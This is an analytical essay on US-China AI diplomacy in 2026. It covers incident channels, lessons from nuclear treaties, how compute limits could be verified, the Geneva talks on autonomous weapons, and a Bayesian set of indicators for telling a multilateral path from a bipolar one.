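Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, doubts that much more will follow the modest September results. He told a panel that they might already be close to the most the relationship can support, because the United States is ahead but China is near enough to believe it can catch up. Chan thinks an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Michael Kratsios, the Trump White House's science and technology adviser, supported dialogue but said it must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Zhu Feng of Nanjing University called the Shenzhen meeting the year's friendliest but expected no substantive change from it.

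These people disagree less about the channel than about what it will lead to. McGuire also thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and serve as a confidence-building measure, and nobody on the hopeful side claims that the rivalry is ending. The record so far fits McGuire's view better. Both governments agreed to steps that required almost no sacrifice, and neither has given up a capability or accepted an inspection. But the record can't show how far cooperation could go, because they have not yet tried anything as difficult as sharing records from a real incident.

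In 2026 the two governments made a small move towards managing their rivalry. This doesn't meet the definition of a step back, because they did not deliberately reduce the rivalry and no near-catastrophe came first. It is what Nye called simple learning, a better means to the same ends. It resembles the hotline of 1963 more than the test ban, except that the hotline had agreed equipment and operators at both ends.

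The causal evidence is also weaker than the order of events suggests. Mythos came before the discussions in May, and the break-in at Hugging Face came before the September agreement, so alarm could explain both. Officials' own accounts support this explanation in the case of Mythos. But Trump and Xi were also meeting three times in a year, had a trade truce to protect, and needed subjects on which they could announce progress. Chan also suggests that Trump felt free to approve the talks because he was confident that the United States was ahead. If he's right, confidence explains part of what the scenario attributes to fear. The alarm over Mythos probably brought the talks forward, while the September channel might have come about without the July break-in.

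Liao told VOA that AI mistakes will keep killing people "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider", which is close to what many participants told Burrows and Mueller-Kaler before 2021. Rather than wait for such an error, he wants governments to work out now how an AI mistake could start, escalate or prolong a war, and he says concrete scenarios of that kind are still lacking. If governments did that work and the incident channel functioned, they would clear up some misunderstandings by phone, and the frightening crisis on which Multilateral Resurgence depends would become less likely.

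## How would a bilateral step back become a multilateral order?

Even if Washington and Beijing stepped back from their rivalry, a multilateral order would still be a long way off. Burrows and Mueller-Kaler describe the transition in a few sentences and mention other countries only as "additional partners" who sign up later. The transition would take at least five stages, and it could stop at any of them.

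| Stage | What it requires | Where it can stop | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk | Two governments willing to meet | One of them suspends the meetings | Begun, though the November round is unconfirmed |
| Confidence-building measures | Named officials, procedures and information to exchange | The channel exists on paper and nobody uses it | An incident channel without public procedures |
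| Two-power agreement | Each side gives up something, and the other can check | Verification fails, or a legislature refuses | A spoken understanding on human control |
| Accession | A benefit for those who join, or almost no cost | The states that matter most stay out | Nothing to join |
| Working institutions | Staff, money and great powers that accept unwelcome decisions | The body meets but cannot decide | Several bodies with few powers |

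Confidence-building measures between the United States and China can succeed completely without involving any other country. Brazil, for example, has no use for a hotline between Washington and Beijing and cannot join it. To involve other countries, the two governments would have to turn an arrangement between themselves into a general rule, such as one that any state whose companies build advanced AI must warn any other state if an escaped system might harm it.

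The third stage can fail because of domestic politics. The United States needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate to ratify a treaty. In 1999 the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, even though the United States had been the first country to sign it. The treaty has never entered into force.

### How the nuclear rules spread

The Partial Test Ban Treaty spread quickly because most countries had no nuclear tests to stop and would get less fallout. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated it and opened it to others in August 1963, and about a hundred governments had signed by October. France and China, which had the most to lose, refused. China called the treaty "a big fraud", exploded its first bomb a year later and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1980.

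The Non-Proliferation Treaty required much more. Washington and Moscow co-chaired the disarmament committee in Geneva and gave it identical drafts in August 1967. Countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 could keep their weapons. All others had to renounce nuclear weapons and admit inspectors, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate "in good faith" on disarmament. Non-aligned countries on the committee had pushed for firmer wording on both points.

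Sixty-two states signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on the day it opened for signature in 1968. Those that could have built a bomb took longer to join. West Germany ratified it in 1975 and Japan in 1976, and both had American military protection, which probably mattered more to them than anything in the treaty. France and China joined in 1992. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons.

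Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race* offers another precedent, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which came out of the American-Soviet space race and declared space the "province of all mankind". Hardly anyone else could launch a rocket then, so this promise, too, required the superpowers to give up little. In 1979 negotiators finished an agreement that would have put the Moon's resources under international management, but neither superpower joined it.

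Some critics saw the nuclear treaties as a form of joint rule by the two superpowers. Alva Myrdal, who had negotiated for Sweden in Geneva, argued in *The Game of Disarmament* (1976) that the superpowers worked together to restrain everyone except themselves. Indian officials later spoke of "nuclear apartheid". The treaties' terms support this criticism to a fair degree. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires Mexico, but not the United States or Russia, to open its nuclear plants to inspectors. An amendment to the test ban needs the consent of all three original parties. When other members called a conference in 1991 to extend the ban to underground tests, American and British opposition was enough to block the change.

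The defence of the condominium is that it worked reasonably well. Kennedy worried in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and more than sixty years later only nine do. Alliances and cost explain some of that, but a treaty that nearly every state has joined must have helped.

An AI agreement would probably be closer to the Non-Proliferation Treaty than to the test ban, because many governments want advanced AI of their own. A cap on the size of new systems would hold back governments that had not yet built a large one. In *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal's spring 2026 survey of 362 people for the Council on Foreign Relations, 43 percent of respondents thought a binding treaty would concentrate AI capabilities in fewer hands. India and Brazil would want something in exchange, such as guaranteed access to models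 or computing power. They would also ask whether inspectors could enter data centres in Texas and Inner Mongolia on the same terms as those in Hyderabad.

### What would inspectors count?

Arms control with the Soviet Union depended on objects that were hard to hide, such as missile silos, which satellites could photograph. Under the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, American inspectors also lived next to a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked what left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah.

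Inspectors could count chips, data centres or AI training runs, the long computations that produce a model. The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* points out that satellites can find large data centres but cannot show what happens inside them. The same building might be used to train a harmless language model or a military system.

Chips are a sensible place to begin because few factories can make the best ones. A register could track each chip from the factory to its owner. But companies have already sold millions of chips, smugglers have moved some of them, and China makes its own. In late 2025 Nvidia developed software that estimates a chip's location from the time its signals take to reach known servers. The software could help enforce a register, but Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia that July over suspected back doors in its chips. Beijing is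 unlikely to trust a tracking tool that an American company controls, so both sides would have to be able to take the tool apart.

The size of a training run follows from the hardware:

operations = chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × time.

An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. At 40 percent of that rate, it would perform roughly 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations in 90 days, so a 90-day run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would need about 32,000 chips. A site that large would be difficult to conceal. However, the Centre for Future Generations cites an estimate that algorithms become about three times more efficient every year. If that continued, a developer could reach the same capability two years later with a ninth of the computation, or about 3,600 chips. The parties would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would bring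 many more sites under inspection.

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty with strict limits. It would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require monitoring of any cluster of more than 16 H100s or the equivalent. Sixteen H100s fit into two ordinary servers, and nobody has ever had to find military equipment that small in every country.

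Yonadav Shavit proposed in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) that the chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, so that inspectors could check what the chips had been doing. The developer would keep a record of the whole run, and inspectors would repeat small parts of it to see whether the snapshots matched. To lie about a run, a developer would have to forge a record that passed this check.

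*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes a broader scheme with six largely independent approaches. One relies on security features in the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three depend on people, for example through protection for whistleblowers. Using several approaches reduces the chance of missing a violation. If each had a 40 percent chance of catching one (an invented number), all six would miss it only about 5 percent of the time, while the three that depend on people would miss it about 22 percent of the time. This calculation assumes that the failures are unrelated, but an undeclared data centre might escape most of the six at once.

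Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually verify such rules, but that engineers have yet to build or stress-test much of the technology. Several problems remain even on paper:

- Inspectors need to see enough to judge a run without being able to steal the model, which may be worth billions of dollars and have military uses.
- Training is getting harder to tell from ordinary use, because developers now improve models by having them attempt huge numbers of tasks, and from outside this looks much like serving customers.
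- Once a model exists, anyone with a copy can run it, so a limit on training does nothing about systems that are already out.
- Autonomy in a weapon can be a software setting. Two identical drones may differ only in whether the operator has to approve the shot, and an army could change that after the inspectors left.

The last problem makes limits on autonomous weapons, the subject of the first US-Chinese negotiation in the 2021 scenario, among the hardest to verify. A limit on very large training runs would be easier to check, but both countries would have to give up more.

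The Centre for Future Generations suggests that, with verification lacking and trust falling, serious cooperation may become possible only after incidents bad enough to force leaders to act. That is plausible as a claim about political will, but monitoring devices take time to build and test, so the engineering, like the drafting, would have to start before the crisis.

### Autonomous weapons in Geneva

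The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is the main forum for rules on weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block a text. In November 2026 they held a five-day review conference in Geneva, which ended before dawn on November 21, two days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control, according to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a committee of the UN General Assembly had passed a resolution in October in which 163 states called for negotiations.

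*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the draft text was weakened. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, so his view of the result is partisan, but the sequence of drafts is informative. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a binding protocol by 2028. On Friday, the chair's screen showed a "framework protocol", a term nobody could quite explain. Later drafts changed this to a protocol, then to an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the draft still included an instruction for states to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to those words, and they were removed by half past three.

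Under the final mandate, a group of government experts must "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" within two years and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and told reporters that a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which watches over the laws of war, regretted the failure to agree on a clear mandate for negotiations (ICRC, 2026). The mandate is a little better than another year of discussion because it has a deadline and is supposed to produce a text, but it binds no one so far.

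Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding measures. China took a softer line. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian article based on reporting by The Guardian, lists China among the countries that supported a new protocol or were open to one. The same article says European and NATO countries were open to a protocol but that Britain, France and Germany opposed a binding law, so "open" evidently includes countries that oppose binding rules. China can also be flexible without giving up much, because its earlier papers to the convention defined an unacceptable autonomous weapon so narrowly that few armies would want one. Among other conditions, the weapon had to evolve by itself and be impossible for humans to switch off.

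Diplomats told The Guardian that the Russians obstructed deliberately while the Americans looked for wording that everyone could accept. Even a firm US-Chinese agreement would therefore not have been enough in Geneva. The two countries would still have had to persuade Moscow or move to a forum where it had no veto.

The American delegation mentioned the Trump-Xi talks about human control of such weapons but remained reluctant to accept a binding treaty. In the scenario, wider rules start from an understanding between the two powers. A loose understanding already existed, and it did not visibly help in Geneva. It may even have given Washington a reason to say that the matter was already being dealt with.

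### Trade, the UN, the summits and Shanghai

Burrows and Mueller-Kaler also expected Washington and Beijing to cooperate on reform of the World Trade Organization. The WTO has 166 members and decides by consensus. Its appeals court stopped hearing cases in December 2019 because the Trump administration would not approve new judges, a policy Biden continued. Before the ministerial conference in Cameroon in March 2026, the two powers wanted different reforms. In September 2025 China had addressed an old American complaint by promising not to claim the special treatment open to developing countries in new negotiations. But in December Washington questioned the most-favoured-nation rule, which China defends and which requires a member that cuts a tariff for one country to cut it for all members.

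Better relations between the two powers could weaken the organisation further. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that their meetings in 2026 produced a bilateral Board of Trade and a framework for reducing tariffs on $30 billion of goods. If the two countries reduce tariffs only on each other's products, they are bypassing the central rule of the multilateral system.

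Cooperation on taxing multinational companies, which is part of the scenario, went further without any crisis. More than 130 countries, including the United States and China, agreed on a global minimum tax in October 2021. Keeping the United States, the strongest member, in the agreement was harder than reaching it, and in January 2026 the group accepted an arrangement that exempts American multinationals from the tax's main provisions.

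On AI itself there are now plenty of institutions, but they have little authority.

| Forum | United States | China | What binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization | Member, blocks appeals judges | Member | Trade rules, though losers can appeal to a court that cannot sit |
| Autonomous-weapons talks (CCW) | Takes part, resists binding rules | Takes part, open to a protocol | Nothing yet |
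| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Voted against the panel's members | Supports them | Nothing |
| AI summits | Signed in 2023 and 2026, refused in 2025 | Signed all three | Nothing |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | Outside | Founder | No known obligations on the conduct of members |

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The panel's 40 experts summarise research without prescribing policy, and its remit excludes military AI. French participants in the 2021 project had proposed something similar, in which experts would agree on the harms and benefits of AI, as they had for climate change, so that governments would at least start from the same facts. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.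 The panel can work without American consent, but it will have more trouble getting information from American companies if Washington discourages them from helping.

The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. In Paris in February 2025, China signed that summit's declaration, but the United States and Britain refused. The United States and China were both among the close to 90 countries and organisations that endorsed the New Delhi declaration in February 2026. Their renewed agreement is less encouraging than it looks, because the declaration was voluntary and contained few commitments.

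China proposed WAICO in July 2025, with headquarters in Shanghai, to coordinate countries' AI strategies, rules and technical standards. Patrick Cronin of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank critical of Beijing, says many developing countries have welcomed it, and that Indonesia endorsed it quickly despite its tradition of staying out of US-Chinese technology contests. He fears that these countries will come to depend on Chinese models, cloud services and standards, giving Beijing lasting influence over them. Joining WAICO would not by itself make a country dependent on China. Indonesia is also applying to join the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that, as Gallo and colleagues note, does not include China. Many governments use the OECD's AI principles. A government that belongs to both organizations avoids committing to either, though its companies may eventually have to choose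 between their standards if these are incompatible.

### Which comes first?

Most of the experts who answered Brandt and Segal's survey were pessimistic about common rules of any kind. On a scale where 100 meant fully coherent governance of AI by 2035, more than 80 percent gave a score below 50, and the median was 29. But when asked what would most likely bring about a binding multilateral agreement, more of them chose a deal between the United States and China than any other route.

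The United States and China have most of the leading developers and most of the computing power, so a rule without them would leave out the systems it was written for. If they agreed, other countries would have a text to join and little hope of a better one. The survey is weak evidence for this view, though, because some 84 percent of respondents who gave their location were based in North America, and fewer than 1 percent in each of sub-Saharan Africa, Latin America, and South and Southeast Asia. Those are the regions where one would expect people to object to joining a deal that two other countries wrote.

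The answers also cast doubt on the trigger in Multilateral Resurgence. More than 70 percent of respondents thought a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent, but 53 percent thought a US-China conflict would fragment it.

A bigger problem is that the current American government does not want to take this route. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Xi, by contrast, called for cooperation on safety. An administration with Trump's views might sign a narrow deal with Beijing because it would involve only two governments and create no body that could later tell American companies what to do. The process would then stop at the third stage.

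China's enthusiasm for institutions also depends partly on who runs them. Burrows and Mueller-Kaler reported that Beijing felt entitled to make rules and not just follow them. WAICO gives it a forum in which Washington has no veto, and American hostility to the UN's work makes that forum easier to promote. Still, China's self-interest doesn't make the offer worthless. The United States had similar motives when it founded much of the post-war order, and other countries joined because they benefited. Accepting a rule that constrained its own developers would be a better sign, but so far nobody outside China can check whether Beijing would do so.

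The alternative is for middle powers to write rules first. Liu, who favours small coalitions of such countries, thinks they don't need identical laws if different rules achieve equivalent security and accountability. Her figures show that they have bargaining power. Germany and South Korea, for instance, purify about 69 percent of the silicon China uses, although China is the largest producer of the raw material. But she notes that when Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea began building its own industry, much as Farrell and Newman would have expected.

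Middle powers have negotiated weapons treaties without the great powers before. When talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) failed to ban landmines and cluster munitions, sympathetic governments negotiated a landmine treaty elsewhere in 1997 and a cluster munitions treaty in 2008. More than a hundred countries joined each. The United States, Russia and China joined neither, and in 2023 Washington sent cluster munitions to Ukraine. Several countries that border Russia have since left the landmine treaty. This method produces real law quickly, but it leaves out the largest armies, and some members reconsider when they feel threatened. Løvold and other campaigners want to try it for autonomous weapons. It would work less well for AI models, because a ban on landmines protects people in the countries that obey it, while a limit on training in Canada would not protect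 Canadians from a system that escapes control in California.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is a test of this approach. It is the first binding international treaty on AI and is open to countries outside Europe. The Biden administration signed it, but the United States has not ratified it and so is not bound by it. The convention does not cover national defence, and China has not signed it.

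The two routes have combined at least once, in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Critics came to see the treaty as a superpower imposition, but it began as an Irish idea. Ireland's foreign minister, Frank Aiken, raised it at the United Nations in 1958, and the General Assembly passed an Irish resolution without opposition in 1961, the year before the Cuban missile crisis. Washington and Moscow took up the idea when it became useful to them and rewrote it to suit their interests. Ireland was also among the seven countries that asked for negotiations on autonomous weapons in 2026. If the experts in Geneva have a decent text by 2028, Washington and Beijing could adopt it after a scare far more quickly than they could write their own, and countries that had helped to draft it would have less reason to call the result a condominium.

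## Which indicators tell the two paths apart?

The summits, AI dialogue and incident channel of 2026 could be the start of a multilateral revival, but two governments that meant to keep competing might well have agreed to them too. An indicator's diagnostic value depends on how much more often it would appear on one path than on the other. Most events that make headlines have little diagnostic value. The most informative ones, such as mutual inspection of data centres, demand a lot from both governments and have not happened.

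### Evidence that fits every hypothesis

A fever is good evidence that a patient is ill but does little to identify the illness. Heuer (1999) uses this example to explain diagnostic value in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a collection of articles he wrote for CIA analysts. The method he describes in the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* starts with a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. The analyst takes one piece of evidence at a time, checks how well it fits each hypothesis, and deletes it if it fits them all equally well.

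Heuer's example is whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. He gave no weight to Saddam Hussein's public statements, because Saddam could threaten retaliation or promise restraint whatever he planned to do. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents would be better evidence, since they were more likely if Iraq was planning to retaliate.

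The analyst then looks mainly for evidence against each hypothesis, because many facts will fit almost any reasonable one. Dhami et al. (2019) describe the method as a way to avoid confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. Tests with working analysts have given mixed results, and Heuer did not promise that the method would produce correct answers.

America's National Indications Center did something similar during the Cold War, watching for 123 types of action to warn of an attack by the Soviet bloc or China. In *A Study in Indications Methodology*, Ramsey and Boerner asked five experienced people to rate how strongly 28 of these actions counted for or against each of seven hypotheses, from a surprise attack to a diplomatic crisis with no military intent. The ratings for limited war and guerrilla war were very similar on the eight indicators analysed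 in detail, so those indicators could hardly have told the two apart.

The judges resolved some of their disagreements once they found that they had understood the hypotheses differently. People rating evidence for a "multilateral revival" would disagree for the same reason if some of them counted a deal between Washington and Beijing and others did not. In the examples and thresholds below, the multilateral path requires other states to have a real say in the rules.

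*Indicators or Signposts of Change*, a summary of a related technique, recommends two lists for each scenario, one of signs that it is happening and one of signs that it is not. Writing both lists in advance makes it harder to claim afterwards to have expected the outcome.

### How much one indicator should change a forecast

Suppose the multilateral path has a 20 percent chance and the bipolar path is the only alternative. All the numbers in this example are illustrative. The odds of the multilateral path are then 1 to 4, and Bayes' rule gives the new odds after an indicator appears:

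new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

An indicator's likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing it on the multilateral path divided by the probability of seeing it on the bipolar path. If the two governments would set up a hotline with a probability of 0.9 on the multilateral path and 0.6 on the bipolar path, the ratio is 1.5. Seeing a hotline set up would then raise the odds of the multilateral path from 1:4 to 1.5:4, or its probability from 20 percent to about 27 percent.

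Now suppose the probability that the two governments would let each other inspect data centres is 0.4 on the multilateral path and 0.02 on the bipolar path. Seeing inspections would then multiply the odds of the multilateral path by 20, from 1:4 to 20:4, and raise its probability from 20 percent to about 83 percent. Inspection is less likely than a hotline on both paths, but it is much stronger evidence if it happens because bipolar rivals would hardly ever allow it.

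The absence of an indicator needs its own calculation. If no hotline appeared, the ratio would be 0.1/0.4, or 0.25, and the chance of the multilateral path would fall from 20 percent to about 6 percent. If no inspections took place, the ratio would be 0.6/0.98, and the chance would fall only to about 13 percent. With these numbers, the absence of a hotline would shift the estimate more than its presence, whereas inspections would shift it more if they happened. Heuer uses the Sherlock Holmes story of the dog that did not bark to make a similar point about missing evidence.

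Nobody has good data on how often rivals would open their data centres, so the 0.02 is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. If the right figure were 0.10, the ratio would be 4, and the same inspection would raise a probability of 20 percent only to 50 percent. Two people could agree on everything that happened and still disagree widely because of this number, so they should at least write down the figure they use.

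### Why related indicators count only once

Suppose an optimist counts a summit, a dialogue, a hotline, a statement of principle, an exchange of testing methods and a friendly press conference, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Multiplying the six ratios gives 11.4, which raises a probability of 20 percent to 74 percent. But this is valid only if the six signals are independent on each path. If they all follow from one decision by two presidents to have a calm year, the correct result is probably much closer to 27 percent, which is what a single signal would give.

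The ratio for the second indicator must therefore use its probability given that the first has appeared. If the probability that a hotline leads to a dialogue is 0.95 on the multilateral path and 0.90 on the bipolar path, the dialogue has a ratio of only about 1.06. Together, the two indicators then raise the probability of the multilateral path from 20 percent to about 28 percent.

One remedy is to choose indicators with different causes. The Centre for Future Generations began its AI scenarios with 25 parameters and kept nine, trying to make them as independent as possible. It left out a public backlash against AI, for example, because a backlash would matter partly by making an international agreement more likely, and such an agreement was already on the list.

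### Twelve indicators

The proposed thresholds in the table apply from January 2027 to the end of 2030, unless a cell gives another date. The last column rates each indicator by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the result is under the scenario it favours than under the other. "Weak" means a ratio below 2, "moderate" means 2 to 5, and "strong" means above 5. These ratings are judgements, because no record exists from which to calculate the ratios. "Early" indicators could appear by the end of 2028. If neither threshold is met, the odds of the two scenarios should change little.

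| Field | Indicator | Source to watch | Threshold for the multilateral path | Threshold for the bipolar path | Diagnostic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Incident hotline | Announcements by both governments | Both name the officials who run it | Neither has done so by the end of 2028 | Weak if it opens, moderate if it never does; early |
| Security | Talks during a quarrel | Both foreign ministries | AI talks take place within three months of a military confrontation or major new sanctions | One side suspends them for six months | Strong, early |
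| Security | Incident records | Government and company incident reports | Both confirm that one gave the other unpublished logs from its own country's developer | A serious cross-border incident brings only denials and accusations | Strong, early |
| Security | Inspection of data centres | Text of the agreement, inspectors' reports | Each side inspects large data centres in the other country at least twice | One side refuses an inspection it had agreed to | Strong, late |
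| Trade | Single chip licences | US Federal Register | Washington approves a newer chip for Chinese buyers | Washington withdraws approval for the H200 | Weak, early |
| Trade | Truce on chips and minerals | Notices from both commerce ministries | Both extend it for at least three years | Both restore the suspended controls for six months | Moderate, early |
| Knowledge | Joint tests of models | Government testing institutes | Each side tests an unreleased model from the other country | One side forbids its developers to share safety tests | Strong, late |
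| Knowledge | Research ties | Studies of who writes papers with whom | US-Chinese collaboration rises relative to chance for three years running | The number of joint AI papers falls to half its 2021 level | Moderate, late |
| Institutions | Binding limits on AI | Treaty texts and ratifications | At least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, accept them | Each power leads an agreement that excludes the other | Strong, late |
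| Institutions | WTO appeals court | WTO records | It reopens, and both powers obey rulings against them | One power leaves the WTO | Moderate, late |
| Third countries | Accession | The treaty's list of members | Ten states with large data centres or AI industries join a US-Chinese rule and get a vote on changes | Each power recruits states for rules the other rejects | Strong, late |
| Third countries | Pressure to choose | US and Chinese export-control lists | Washington removes the five countries it added to its chip-licence rules in November 2026 | It adds five more, or either power punishes firms merely for having partners in the other country | Moderate, early |

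The threshold for binding limits comes from the Centre for Future Generations. Meeting it wouldn't quite establish that the order is multilateral, because Washington and Beijing could write the text and press 18 others to sign it. The accession row therefore covers whether the new members get a vote.

The row on pressure to choose should be easy to check because each addition to the November chip rule's list of destinations would be public. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the rule named five destinations and created a procedure for adding more.

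### Signals that both paths produce

The number of summits shows how much leaders are talking but not what they have conceded, since leaders meet out of distrust as well as trust. Kennedy and Khrushchev met in Vienna in June 1961, and ten weeks later East Germany began to build the Berlin Wall. Trump and Xi had met three times by late November 2026, and The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that a fourth meeting was expected in Miami in December.

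Statements of principle are even weaker indicators. On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States wanted to "de-risk, not to decouple", according to The Straits Times. Five days later BIS announced the new limits on renting chips abroad. Officials could call those limits de-risking too, so the phrase rules out almost no policy.

After returning from Shenzhen, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what they would be or when the two governments would negotiate them. The announcement was a change for Trump, who had argued that regulation would hold back American companies, so it deserves slightly more weight than a routine phrase. It would deserve much more if the guardrails stopped an American company from doing something it wanted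 to do.

A friendlier tone can even be a bad sign. The judges in Ramsey and Boerner's experiment treated a sudden softening of Soviet propaganda during a crisis as one of the indicators of total war rather than limited war. Ramsey and Boerner thought the likely reason was deception, because a government preparing a surprise attack would want its victim to relax. There is no evidence of anything like that in 2026, but the example shows why an analyst should ask who else might make the same statement.

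*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews.com, compares the incident channel to a nuclear hotline in its headline. The comparison is reasonable, but it is a reason not to treat the channel as proof of a revival, because the United States and the Soviet Union kept their hotline from 1963 until the end of the Cold War while leading two hostile blocs. If anything, the 0.6 in the illustrative calculation is too low.

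A single chip licence is weak evidence because too many motives could explain it. Washington might approve a sale to improve relations, to earn money for Nvidia or to slow the growth of Chinese chipmakers. KJZZ describes a divided cabinet, with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in favour of selling chips to China and Bessent more hawkish, so a licence may show only which side prevailed that month. Trump said he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none, but added that China would make its own if America refused.

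Chip restrictions are also weaker evidence for the bipolar path than they look. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the rule on rented chips took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Together, the two events are roughly what one would expect from rivals who want to avoid a complete break.

### Signals that cost something

Acts that would hurt a government if it planned to keep racing are better evidence of its intentions than signals it could easily fake. The four strongest kinds are sharing sensitive information, accepting limits that the other side can check, keeping channels open during a quarrel, and letting third states into the agreement.

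A country has something to lose by sharing information that reveals an unreleased system's abilities or embarrasses the country. Records of the Hugging Face break-in would no longer be a good test, because OpenAI has published its own report and a government would lose nothing by passing it on. The table therefore specifies unpublished logs. Those logs could still be selective, so the receiving side's technical staff would need to check them against what they saw on their own networks.

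Restraint helps tell the two paths apart only if a government gives up something it would otherwise have done. A promise not to build a weapon that no army wants would not count, nor would a pause that a company had already planned for technical reasons. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that American officials kept chip controls out of the proposal, which they made in September. If a later agreement exchanged looser chip controls for inspections of Chinese data centres, both sides would have given something up, and each would have a reason to make sure the other complied.

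Governments often suspend talks to show displeasure, as China did when it cut off military contacts after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022. AI officials meeting throughout a future confrontation over the island would therefore be a real change. That would be strong evidence against the claim that competition excludes all cooperation. It would be weaker evidence that a multilateral order is coming, since American and Soviet naval officers also kept meeting through bad years of the Cold War.

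Accession by other countries is the best evidence that an agreement has become more than a bargain between two powers. But the number of signatures can mislead, because most of the hundred or so countries that quickly signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty had no nuclear tests to give up. If India, Japan or the United Arab Emirates accepted inspectors in its data centres, that would be much stronger evidence than fifty signatures from countries without large data centres. It would be stronger still if the countries accepting inspectors could block changes to the agreement.

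### Early signs and late ones

The strongest indicators tend to appear last. By the time ten states have joined an inspection agreement, for example, it will already be clear which path the world is on. A government deciding where to buy chips may therefore find a moderate indicator in 2027 more useful than a strong one in 2032.

Paul Triolo told VOA that an incident channel would need domestic reporting rules, so those rules would be one early sign. A reporting law alone would be weak evidence, since a government might want one only to supervise its companies. An agreed alert threshold, with technical staff assigned to apply it, would be moderate evidence that the channel was meant to work.

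The first tests come in January 2027, when the main suspensions in the trade truce expire. The public comment period on the chip rule closes on January 19, and BIS may then change the rule. Another two-month extension of the truce would be weak evidence for either path. A three-year truce, or a final chip rule that covers five more countries, would meet a threshold in the table.

Confrontation before a crisis does little to tell the two paths apart, because Multilateral Resurgence also begins with years of it. Suppose broad secondary sanctions would appear during those years with a probability of 0.7 on the multilateral path and 0.8 on the bipolar path. Seeing them would lower a 20 percent estimate for the multilateral path only to about 18 percent. The Centre for Future Generations' test for an escalating AI rivalry has the same limitation. It is met when both governments have launched large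 projects, such as investments of more than $10 billion, to win a decisive strategic advantage. They could easily meet it a year before a near-catastrophe made them reconsider.

The two paths differ most in the first year or so after a crisis. The hotline agreement and the test ban both came within ten months of the Cuban missile crisis. If 12 months passed after a comparable US-Chinese crisis and neither government had accepted any checkable restraint, the case for the multilateral path would be much weaker. Restoring the channels that existed before the crisis should not count, since the two governments have done that several times without reducing their rivalry.

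### Signs of something else

The calculations so far include only two outcomes, so evidence against one counted as evidence for the other. Heuer's first step is to list every reasonable hypothesis, so the list here must also include outcomes outside the two scenarios.

Adding one more outcome changes the inspection example considerably. Suppose the multilateral path has a 20 percent chance, a two-power condominium has 10 percent and the bipolar path has 70 percent. Two governments running a condominium would have as much reason to inspect each other's data centres as two governments building a wider order, so give inspection a probability of 0.4 on both of those paths and 0.02 on the bipolar path. After an inspection, the chance of the multilateral path is

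(0.20 × 0.40) / (0.20 × 0.40 + 0.10 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.02) = 0.60.

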